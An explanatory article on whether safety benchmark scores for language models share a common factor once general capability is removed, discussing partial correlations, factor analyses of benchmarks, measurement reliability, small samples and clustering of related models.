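# Whether a general safety factor remains after removing the general capability factor

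## The question, and what it means to remove a general capability factor

AI developers and outside researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test capability, such as mathematics, reading or general knowledge. Others test safety, such as whether a model helps with dangerous requests or expresses more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on most of the others, and a single dimension, the capability factor, explains most of the variation between models on these tests. Many safety scores also rise along this dimension. So when two safety scores rise and fall together across models, they may have something related to safety in common, or both may simply reflect capability. It is an open question whether there is also a general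 safety factor, a second dimension, distinct from capability, along which many different safety scores rise together.

Suppose that across a set of models (a panel), scores for truthfulness and for resistance to attack correlate at 0.7, and each also correlates at 0.8 with capability. Capability alone would then make the two safety scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so only the remaining 0.06 needs another explanation. That remainder is small even though 0.7 is about as high as the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found to be 67.5%.

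The partial correlation puts that excess on the usual scale from −1 to 1. For two safety scores X and Y and a capability score C, with r for an ordinary correlation, the formula is:

partial correlation of X and Y given C = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²) × (1 − r_YC²))

In the invented case both capability correlations are 0.8, so the square root reduces to 1 − 0.64, and the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.17. A longer method gives the same number and shows more clearly what it means. The first step is to predict each model's truthfulness and resistance to attack separately from its capability score, and keep the prediction errors, called residuals. For example, a model with a predicted truthfulness score of 70 and an actual score of 74 has a residual of +4. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

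The partial correlation depends heavily on how strongly each safety score correlates with capability. If those correlations were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.8, a raw correlation of 0.7 would shrink only to 0.68. If they stayed at 0.8 but the raw correlation were 0.5, the partial correlation would be −0.39. Two safety scores can therefore be positively correlated across all models but negatively correlated among models of equal capability.

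### The four properties and how researchers score them

Researchers measure two kinds of robustness separately. The first is robustness to perturbed inputs, which a tester measures by adding typing errors to a question or rewording it and checking whether the model still answers correctly. The score is either accuracy on the altered questions or the drop in accuracy from the unaltered ones. The choice matters because more capable models answer more questions correctly, including altered ones. The second is robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the share of attacks that succeed, but Ren and colleagues used the share that fail so that a higher number meant a safer model on every test.

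Truthfulness means that what a model asserts is true. Testers usually measure it with questions that have a tempting false answer, often a popular misconception. TruthfulQA is the best-known set of such questions. The score is the share of true answers. The questions are either multiple-choice or free-form, and a person or another model judges the free-form replies. A model can answer falsely because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it repeats a claim it could have identified as false, and both kinds of error lower the score equally.

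Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty should be right. The common measure, expected calibration error, is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Lower is better, so the sign has to be flipped before comparing it with other safety scores. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being very accurate, for example if it always reports 50% confidence and gets half its answers right.

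Harmlessness means that a model does not produce harmful content when someone asks for it directly. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has prompts for each of its hazard categories, and an evaluator marks every response as safe or unsafe. The evaluator mistakenly flags safe responses much more often than it passes unsafe ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on this kind of test, so other benchmarks count refusals of harmless requests.

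Harmlessness and jailbreak robustness are easy to confuse because both are measured by counting unsafe responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates them by testing each system with plain harmful prompts and again under attack. The difference between the two unsafe rates, called the Resilience Gap, was 7.57 percentage points overall. A system that gives unsafe responses to 30% of prompts under attack could have a baseline rate without attacks of 5% or 28%, and the attacks had a large effect only in the first case. The benchmark's grade is based on the rate under attack, which includes the baseline, so it will correlate somewhat with a harmlessness score for that reason alone. The gap is also an imperfect measure of robustness, because attacks have less room to raise the unsafe rate when the baseline is already high. In sexual content, the hazard category with the highest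 baseline, the unsafe rate was 2.64 points lower under attack.

### From a table of scores to a factor

All the analyses start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ren and colleagues filled theirs with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not outweigh the others.

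Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when two columns of scores are plotted against each other, while Spearman's measures only how closely the two columns agree on the order of the models. This difference matters when scores flatten out near a benchmark's ceiling. If two safety scores both follow capability along a curve, and an analyst removes capability with a straight line, both sets of residuals keep some of the curve and correlate with each other as a result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of what makes pairs of 38 models fail together, addressed this by converting scores to ranks before removing capability. Ranking straightens any relation that only rises or only falls.

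A principal component is a weighted sum of the columns, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Ren and colleagues used the first principal component as their measure of capability. It captured 70.8% of the variation between their chat models. A model's capability score is its value on that sum. Among the models they list, scores range from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat.

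A latent factor differs slightly from a principal component in that it is an unobserved variable that is supposed to cause the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is its position on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that test. L holds the loadings, which are how strongly each score depends on each factor. Kearns notes that reading a principal component as a factor amounts to using the same equation with e set to zero. If an awkward answer format lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, a latent factor analysis can leave that loss in e, whereas a principal component partly absorbs it. He also suspects that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size, in which case "removing capability"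 would largely mean removing the effect of size.

### The equation, and three predictions

With those pieces in hand, the hypothesis of a general safety factor fits on one line:

score = a × capability + b × safety + test-specific part + noise

Capability and safety are properties of the model, and a and b are the benchmark's loadings on those two factors. For a pure capability benchmark, b is zero. The test-specific part is the amount a given model consistently gains or loses on that one benchmark. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same test.

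Psychologists call this arrangement the bifactor model, which *Examining the Structure of Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale with Chinese Population* traces to Holzinger and Swineford. In the version that *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* describes, a general factor loads on every test, each test also loads on one grouping factor that it shares with some of the others, and the factors are uncorrelated. The term "general safety factor" can mislead, because in this model capability is the general factor and the safety factor is a grouping factor, general only across safety tests.

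The two factors are uncorrelated by convention. If capable models are safer because they are capable (for example, because they better understand what a request would lead to), the equation counts that benefit in the a × capability term. Finding no general safety factor would therefore mean that no factor beyond capability links the different safety scores as a group. The scores could still be informative, and capability could still improve safety.

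The safety factor in the invented case can be small. If both scores have a = 0.8 and the same b, the equation gives a raw correlation of 0.64 + b², so b must be about 0.24 for the correlation to be 0.70. Capability then accounts for 64% of the variance in each score and the safety factor for 6%. The remaining 30% is test-specific or noise.

If there is no safety factor, b is zero everywhere, and the residuals of different safety scores should be uncorrelated apart from chance. If there is a general one, the residuals should correlate positively in all six pairs of the four properties. If there are instead several narrow factors, the residuals should correlate within clusters but not between them. For example, harmlessness and jailbreak robustness might correlate because readiness to refuse raises both scores, and truthfulness and calibration might correlate because recognizing the limits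 of one's knowledge raises both.

The average correlation cannot distinguish two separate clusters from a weak general factor. If the two pairs within clusters correlate at 0.6 and the four pairs across clusters at zero, the mean over all six pairs is 0.2, the same as if a weak general factor made every pair correlate at 0.2. Distinguishing them requires looking at each pair's correlation, and it helps a great deal to have all four properties measured on the same models. With only three properties, a single factor has three loadings to fit three correlations, and it can match almost any positive set. With four properties, it has four loadings to fit six correlations, so it can fail to fit them.

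### Differences between models, and changes within one

All of this concerns differences between models. A positive residual correlation would mean that models which are more truthful than their capability predicts also tend to be more robust than their capability predicts. It would not mean that making one model more truthful makes it more robust. Practised typists, for example, are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Safety properties could easily be correlated across language models simply because some developers train hard for all of them while others do little safety training, even if training for one property has no effect on the rest.

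*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) illustrates how much a pooled correlation can shrink when group averages are removed. It tested 10 models in 10 languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, general-knowledge scores correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and at +0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlations to −0.03 and +0.23. So when a model knew more in a language than the two averages would predict, attacks on it in that language did not succeed any less often. The subtraction removes differences between languages as well as between models, so the drop is not all due to the models. Still, the pooled −0.47 would be a poor guide to what happens when one model's knowledge improves.

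A pooled correlation may not hold within a smaller group of models either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that the correlation between capability and safety was positive among some developers' models and negative among others'. The correlation averaged −0.14 for the misalignment measure and +0.26 for jailbreak safety.

Differences "between models" are differences between the models that were tested. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the way people do. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and the set of models in use changes much faster than any human population. A factor found in one year's panel could be absent from the next year's.

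No published study appears to have scored one panel of models on all four properties and then removed capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had much of the necessary data, with 53 models and 39 safety benchmarks, but it correlated unadjusted rankings and left removing the first principal component to future work. The available evidence consists of separate factor analyses of capability benchmarks and of safety benchmarks, correlations of single safety properties with capability, and a few capability-adjusted correlations between pairs of safety scores.

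## Factor analyses of capability benchmarks

The first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three capability factors rather than one. It used the published results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmark scores. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, and a three-factor model explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), based on the tasks that loaded on each.

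The three factors correlated with one another (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning). But models with instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions and answering questions, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single capability score would average over this difference and leave it in the residuals.

HELM also includes a few tests related to safety, and three of them loaded mainly on the reasoning factor. TruthfulQA had a loading of 1.03, BBQ (a test of social bias) 1.01, and CivilComments (a test of recognizing toxic comments) 0.83. Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate. TruthfulQA also correlated at 0.92 with GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, so in this panel the mathematics scores could account for about 85% of the variation in truthfulness scores.

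That would leave very little variation in truthfulness to explain, but the evidence is weak. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and the next-highest model scored 1.04. Two models that far ahead of the rest can produce a very high correlation almost by themselves. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its RMSEA, which measures the gap between the correlations the factor model implies and those in the data, was 0.26, and values above 0.08 or 0.10 usually count as poor. Burnell and colleagues expected a weak fit with so few language models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and the tasks fell into much the same groups.

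Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed many more language models. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They expected to find several factors like the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but no statistical model with that structure fitted acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, on which every benchmark loaded, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The size of the language models explained only 25% of the variation in that factor.

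The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different tests. HELM includes tests of how well a model predicts raw text, which instruction tuning can make worse, and the leaderboard had none. The results are also more similar than "three factors" and "one factor" make them sound, because the three factors correlate with one another and so have something general in common.

### From benchmark scores to training compute

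In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how future models would do on difficult tasks without training any models themselves. They started with benchmark scores for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

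The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

The next step was to relate the components to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would have used about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

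capability score ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

The line explained more than 90% of the variation within a model family. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute.

Finally, they predicted scores on new tasks from a weighted sum of the components, using an S-shaped curve to keep predictions between 0 and 1. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require acting as an agent. This is good evidence that the components describe something beyond the benchmarks used to derive them. Kearns reports that three components gave the best predictions, so the smaller ones are useful too.

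Compute is a poor stand-in for capability because model families differ in how much capability they get from it. If one family gets unusually high capability from its compute, its models will beat the compute-based prediction on every safety test that depends on capability, and those safety residuals will correlate even if no safety factor exists. The capability score of Ruan and colleagues avoids this problem, but TruthfulQA is one of its inputs, so removing the score necessarily removes some truthfulness too.

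### A leaderboard that included TruthfulQA

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) tested whether one factor could explain the scores of 3,792 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. That version had six benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and TruthfulQA. All six loaded on the factor. ARC had the highest loading (0.997) and TruthfulQA the lowest (0.652), so the factor left 57.5% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores unexplained.

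The one-factor model fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.304. Federiakin improved the fit by allowing the residuals of some pairs of benchmarks to correlate. He added these correlations one at a time, each time choosing the one expected to improve the fit most and then refitting the model. The first was between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (−0.56). The second was between MMLU and GSM8K (+0.40), which he attributes to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. A third, between WinoGrande and ARC, produced an impossible negative variance for ARC, so he kept only the first two. With those two, the RMSEA fell to 0.209, which is still poor.

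Federiakin's fitted values imply that HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores correlated at about +0.46 across the models. The correlation turns negative once the general capability factor is removed, meaning that among models with the same position on that factor, those with higher HellaSwag scores tended to have lower TruthfulQA scores.

Federiakin's explanation is that common sense, as HellaSwag tests it, can conflict with factual accuracy. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, whereas many TruthfulQA questions have a plausible answer that is false. A model that favours familiar-sounding text would therefore score higher on HellaSwag and lower on TruthfulQA. Instruction tuning could also produce the link. In Burnell and colleagues' panel, it was associated with higher scores on the factor that included TruthfulQA but had no clear relation to the factor that included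 HellaSwag. The two benchmarks correlated at only 0.30 in that panel.

Neither explanation is evidence for or against a general safety factor, since HellaSwag is a capability benchmark. But the link shows that the TruthfulQA residual reflects something besides truthfulness. If a second safety benchmark also penalized models for favouring familiar-sounding text, its residual would correlate with TruthfulQA's for that reason.

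Federiakin also analysed the leaderboard's second version, with 1,543 models and six harder benchmarks, once using raw scores and once using scores corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The correction hardly changed the loadings of the two benchmarks closest to the general factor, but it substantially changed the residual correlations. The analysis needed five of these for the raw scores and four for the corrected scores, and only two pairs of benchmarks appeared in both sets. A scoring decision that barely affects the capability factor can therefore create or remove a residual correlation.

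### Newer models and benchmarks

Newer benchmarks still show a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those expected from random data of the same size, supported a single factor. This factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

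Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17 (its methods note counts 15). The median was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category. Some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. One benchmark in the collection covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Correlations may be lower between tests that cover only recent models.

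In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explained less of the variance, about half. Much of the difference is probably due to the more varied tests, which included agent tasks, games and video questions as well as mathematics and coding. The data also had many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates based on similar cases.

The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes the pattern as weak evidence that benchmark scores reflect developers'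 priorities as well as a single underlying ability.

Adjusting for models' release dates, to account for progress over time, removes some of what capability benchmarks have in common but leaves most of it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted, which reduced that share to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71.

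The "fall" in the title is less certain. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specializing in different skills. It could also be chance, since each period has only seven models, or newer models could be approaching the maximum score on some tests.

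Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated the residuals of the five benchmarks. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, and grade-school mathematics and programming at +0.53, but seven of the ten pairs were negative and the average was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs between skills. However, removing the component would produce an average of about −1/4 even if there were no trade-offs. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five residuals must add up to roughly zero, and a model that scores above its prediction on some tests must score below it on others. The correlations of +0.59 and +0.53 are more informative, but parallel analysis did not support a second factor.

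The same arithmetic applies to any safety benchmark used to calculate the capability score. If two safety benchmarks are both used, removing the score pushes their residuals towards a negative correlation and could hide a safety factor. Calculating capability from capability benchmarks only, as Ren and colleagues did in *Safetywashing*, avoids this problem.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model from more than 4,000 leaderboard models' answers to individual questions. They compared six arrangements of factors and chose a bifactor model with a separate factor for each benchmark. A more flexible version, in which the benchmark factors could correlate, had a slightly better RMSEA (0.04 instead of 0.05). But it was much worse at telling right from wrong answers in held-out data, scoring 0.77 instead of 0.95 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance.

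None of the six arrangements accounted for all the correlations between questions. Some pairs remained related after the analysis removed the general factor and the benchmark factors. Flexible models also still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that a factor measures what its name suggests.

Their results also show which factors depend on model size and which on training. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 1.05 increase in the general factor, a very stable estimate. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as ending a reply with a given phrase, hardly changed with size. It was 1.82 higher in models that the leaderboard marked as using a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning. Those models were also lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning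 about long stories, although that estimate was less stable. Federiakin found a negative residual link between the same two benchmarks in both the raw and the corrected scores.

Both studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm each other. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of the leaderboard's thousands of entries are modified copies of a few base models, so treating the entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are. They adjusted for this by including each entry's contributor in their analysis.

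### Why the choice of capability measure matters

Kearns argues that the analysis should include model size as a separate variable. In his structured capabilities model, size influences a model's capabilities, which influence its benchmark scores. When fitted to leaderboard results, this model did better than an ordinary latent factor model on measures of fit that reward simplicity. The dominant factor also disappeared, which supports his suspicion that this factor is largely a proxy for size.

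Even if he is right, adjusting safety scores for size directly, without using the benchmarks, would remove too little of the effect of capability. Suppose two safety scores each correlate at 0.8 with capability and have nothing else in common, so their correlation with each other is 0.64. If size explains 25% of the variation in capability, as Ilić and Gignac found, it correlates with capability at 0.5 and with each safety score at 0.4. Adjusting for size then leaves a partial correlation of (0.64 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.57, which could be mistaken for a strong safety factor although the example contains none. Adjusting for size would also exclude many of the most capable models from the panel, because developers of proprietary models often keep size and compute secret.

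The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number and can include models tested on different subsets of them. It represents some skills much better than others. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

Choosing between a principal component and a latent factor usually affects the broad ranking of models less than the ranking at the top, because both scores reflect what most of the benchmarks have in common. At the top, the choice can matter a lot. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's overall ranking with a ranking by their general factor, adjusted for size, training and contributor. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by the general factor. A study of safety in the most capable models could therefore get different residuals depending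 on which score it removed.

All of these measures share a weakness if an analyst removes only one dimension. Suppose two safety scores each load 0.7 on general capability and 0.4 on instruction following, and these two abilities are uncorrelated. The safety scores then correlate at 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. Removing general capability leaves a partial correlation of 0.16 / 0.51 = 0.31, all of it from instruction following. Instruction following is a plausible confounder because many safety tests require a model to follow a rule or answer in a set format. "Claudiness" could have a similar effect. If Claude models also did better on several safety tests than their general capability predicts, the residuals of those tests would correlate with one another and with skill at office tasks.

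Adjusting for several capability dimensions would reduce this problem, but it can also remove too much. If Anthropic's training made its models better at both office tasks and a wide range of safety tests, removing "Claudiness" as a second capability dimension would also remove part of a genuine safety factor. An analyst cannot tell from capability benchmarks alone which adjustment is right, so a convincing result should hold both with one capability dimension removed and with several.

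After Federiakin removed the general factor from capability benchmark scores, MMLU and GSM8K still had a residual correlation of 0.40 because of the mathematics and science they share. A residual correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between two safety benchmarks would therefore be unremarkable, and could come from overlapping questions or skills. Positive residual correlations among safety tests with little overlap in content, format or scoring would be stronger evidence for a general safety factor.

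## What statistics can and cannot show after capability is removed

Overlapping questions can produce residual correlations of 0.2 or 0.3, but so can the adjustment for capability, even when two safety scores have only capability in common. The adjustment can also hide a real safety factor or make it look like a trade-off.

### A noisy measure of capability

Some of the variance in any capability score comes from noise and the quirks of particular benchmarks. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true capability. If two safety scores each load 0.8 on true capability and share nothing else, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adjusting for true capability would bring this correlation to zero.

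An analyst has to adjust for a measure instead. If its reliability is 0.8, it correlates with true capability at √0.8 = 0.894, and with each safety score at 0.8 × 0.894 = 0.716. The partial correlation is then:

(0.64 − 0.716²) / (1 − 0.716²) = (0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.26

The measure misses a fifth of the variation in capability, which stays in both sets of residuals and makes them correlate. A measure with a reliability of 0.9 would leave a correlation of 0.15, and one with a reliability of 0.5 would leave 0.47. Adjusting for model size, which left 0.57, is equivalent to using a measure with a reliability of 0.25.

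*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Adjusting for the ratings left a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations.

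Larger samples make this error more likely because they make any correlation easier to detect, including a spurious one. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that with 30,000 observations, a reliability of 0.8 and correlations of only 0.2 with the confounding variable, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 25% of the time. For the two safety scores above, a sample of 4,000 leaderboard models would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.29 for the partial correlation, although the true value is zero.

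Noise in the safety scores shrinks residual correlations towards zero, which can hide a real safety factor. A poor capability measure can have the opposite effect and make a safety factor appear when none exists.

Benchmark scores are usually repeatable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* estimated reliability by splitting each benchmark's questions into random halves and comparing the models' scores on the two. The estimates were 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the example, a reliability of 0.96 would leave a partial correlation of only 0.07. But split-half reliability measures only how much a score depends on which questions the test included. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not planning or tool use. A combination of the two could be almost perfectly repeatable and still correlate at only 0.9 with the capability that affects safety scores. That would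 be equivalent to a reliability of 0.81 and would bring the partial correlation back to 0.25.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend latent-variable models, which estimate the noise from how well several measures of the same thing agree. They tried this on data from 604 adults who had filled in two personality questionnaires that both measured extraversion. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's extraversion score seemed to predict many kinds of behaviour independently of the other. In the latent-variable models, the two almost never showed independent effects.

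They suggest that an analyst with only one capability measure repeat the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. For two safety scores, the analyst divides r_XC × r_YC, r_XC² and r_YC² in the partial correlation formula by the assumed reliability. In the example, the estimate is 0.26 if the measure is perfectly reliable, 0.16 if its reliability is 0.9, zero at 0.8 and −0.34 at 0.7. A modest partial correlation can therefore change sign across fairly plausible assumptions.

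### Removing part of what the study is testing

A second error, as in Krakauer's analysis, comes from calculating the capability score from the same benchmarks whose residuals the analyst then correlates. The exact result is easiest to derive for three scores that all correlate equally with one another. Once the first principal component is gone, each model's three residuals add up to zero, so the variance of that sum is zero too. If each residual has variance v and each pair has covariance c:

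3v + 6c = 0, so c / v = −1/2

Every pair of residuals correlates at exactly −0.5. For p equally correlated scores, the equation becomes pv + p(p − 1)c = 0, so each pair of residuals correlates at −1/(p − 1). With one score for each of the four safety properties, all six residual correlations would be −0.33.

The correlations left after removing the first principal component do not depend on why the scores correlated. Suppose three safety scores each load 0.6 on capability and 0.6 on a separate safety factor. Removing true capability would leave partial correlations of 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56, which is strong evidence of a safety factor. But removing the first component of the three scores leaves correlations of −0.5, which looks like a trade-off.

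If the scores correlate unequally, the weights in the first component differ and so do the residual correlations, but a weighted sum of the residuals is still zero. Adding capability benchmarks weakens the built-in negative correlation, which is only −0.08 among fourteen equally correlated benchmarks. But if most of the benchmarks are safety benchmarks, the first component may largely be the safety factor, and the analyst would be removing the factor they are testing for.

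### Small panels and parallel analysis

Most safety studies test no more than a few dozen models, and correlations from so few models vary a lot by chance. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). After adjustment for one variable, z has a standard error of 1/√(n − 4), where n is the number of models. For a partial correlation of 0.3 among 20 models, z is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.25. The 95% interval, converted back to a correlation, runs from about −0.18 to 0.66. Such a result is compatible with either a slight trade-off or a strong common factor.

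The chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 20 models is only about 24%. To raise that chance (the study's power) to 80%, a study needs:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.3095)² + 4 ≈ 86 independent models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of +0.02 among 18 models between how well a model recognized harmless agent behaviour as harmless and how safely it responded to harmful tasks. An early result from seven models had suggested a trade-off between these two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64. A quarter of random sets of seven from the 18 produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

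The average residual correlation over several pairs is less noisy than the correlation for a single pair. If the true residual correlations were all zero, an estimate of one of them from 20 models would have a standard error of about 0.24, while the average of all six would have one of about 0.10. So a small panel might show that something remains after adjustment, but it could not show whether that is one general factor or two narrow ones. Averaging does not correct for noise in the capability measure, which pushes all six correlations up together.

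Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors the data support. Principal component analysis always finds a largest component, even in random numbers, so they need to know how large a component could be by chance. They generate many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, analyse each in the same way, and keep only the real components that are larger than the corresponding random ones. They usually measure a component's size by its eigenvalue. A component with an eigenvalue of 2 captures as much variance as two benchmarks.

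*Safety, or Just Capability?* applied parallel analysis to 18 models with five scores each, three for safety and two for capability. Shuffling each column of scores separately removes any relation between them, but the largest eigenvalue was still typically 1.71, about a third of the total variance. A component needed an eigenvalue above 2.18 to be kept. When the scores were converted to ranks, the largest component of the real data had an eigenvalue of 2.04 (40.8% of the variance), so the analysis kept no factors. With the original scores, it had an eigenvalue of about 2.4 (48.7%), which is above the threshold. With so few models, whether a factor appears can depend on whether the scores are converted to ranks.

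Parallel analysis keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from random data. In a large panel of models, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so even weak factors pass. Kearns applied the method to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems, and found support for five factors. Removing the effect of model size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 but increased the number of factors to six, with the sixth barely over the threshold.

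Parallel analysis also cannot distinguish a safety factor from leftover capability. If noise in the capability measure leaves the residuals of four safety scores all correlated with each other at 0.26, their first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.26 = 1.78. In a panel of thousands, that component would easily count as a factor.

### Related models

The figure of 86 models assumes each one is an independent observation. Models from the same developer often share training data, methods and a base model, so a second model from a developer adds less information than the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimated how closely models are related from the text they produce, and used those estimates to predict about 48% of the variation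 in the models' benchmark scores.

The standard correction for such clustering, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to groups of similar test prompts, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), for example, five models judged the same software packages, and their answers correlated at about 0.52. The design effect was therefore about 3.1, so the five answers gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

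Clustering affects a correlation between two scores only to the extent that both scores cluster, so ρ is roughly the product of their within-group correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* provides figures for a rough estimate. Among 33 models from seven developers, after adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57% of the variation in scores for resisting jailbreaks. Multiplying these shares gives a ρ of about 0.194. With an average of 4.7 models per developer, the design effect is 1.72, so the 33 models provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

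Testing more models from the same developers increases the effective sample size only up to a limit. With 12 developers, as in that audit's largest panel, and the same amount of clustering, the limit is 12 / 0.194 = 62, however many models each developer releases. A study of hundreds of models could therefore still fall short of the equivalent of 86 independent models.

One way to account for clustering is to resample by developer. The analyst repeatedly draws developers at random, allowing repeats, includes all the models from each developer drawn, and recalculates the correlation to see how much it varies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for a partial correlation of +0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance, based on 19 models from eight developers, and found a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Treating the 19 models as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly +0.4 to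 +0.9.

Analyses of pairs of models require the same care, because pairs that share a model are not independent. The 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* form 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them, so the study resampled whole models instead of pairs.

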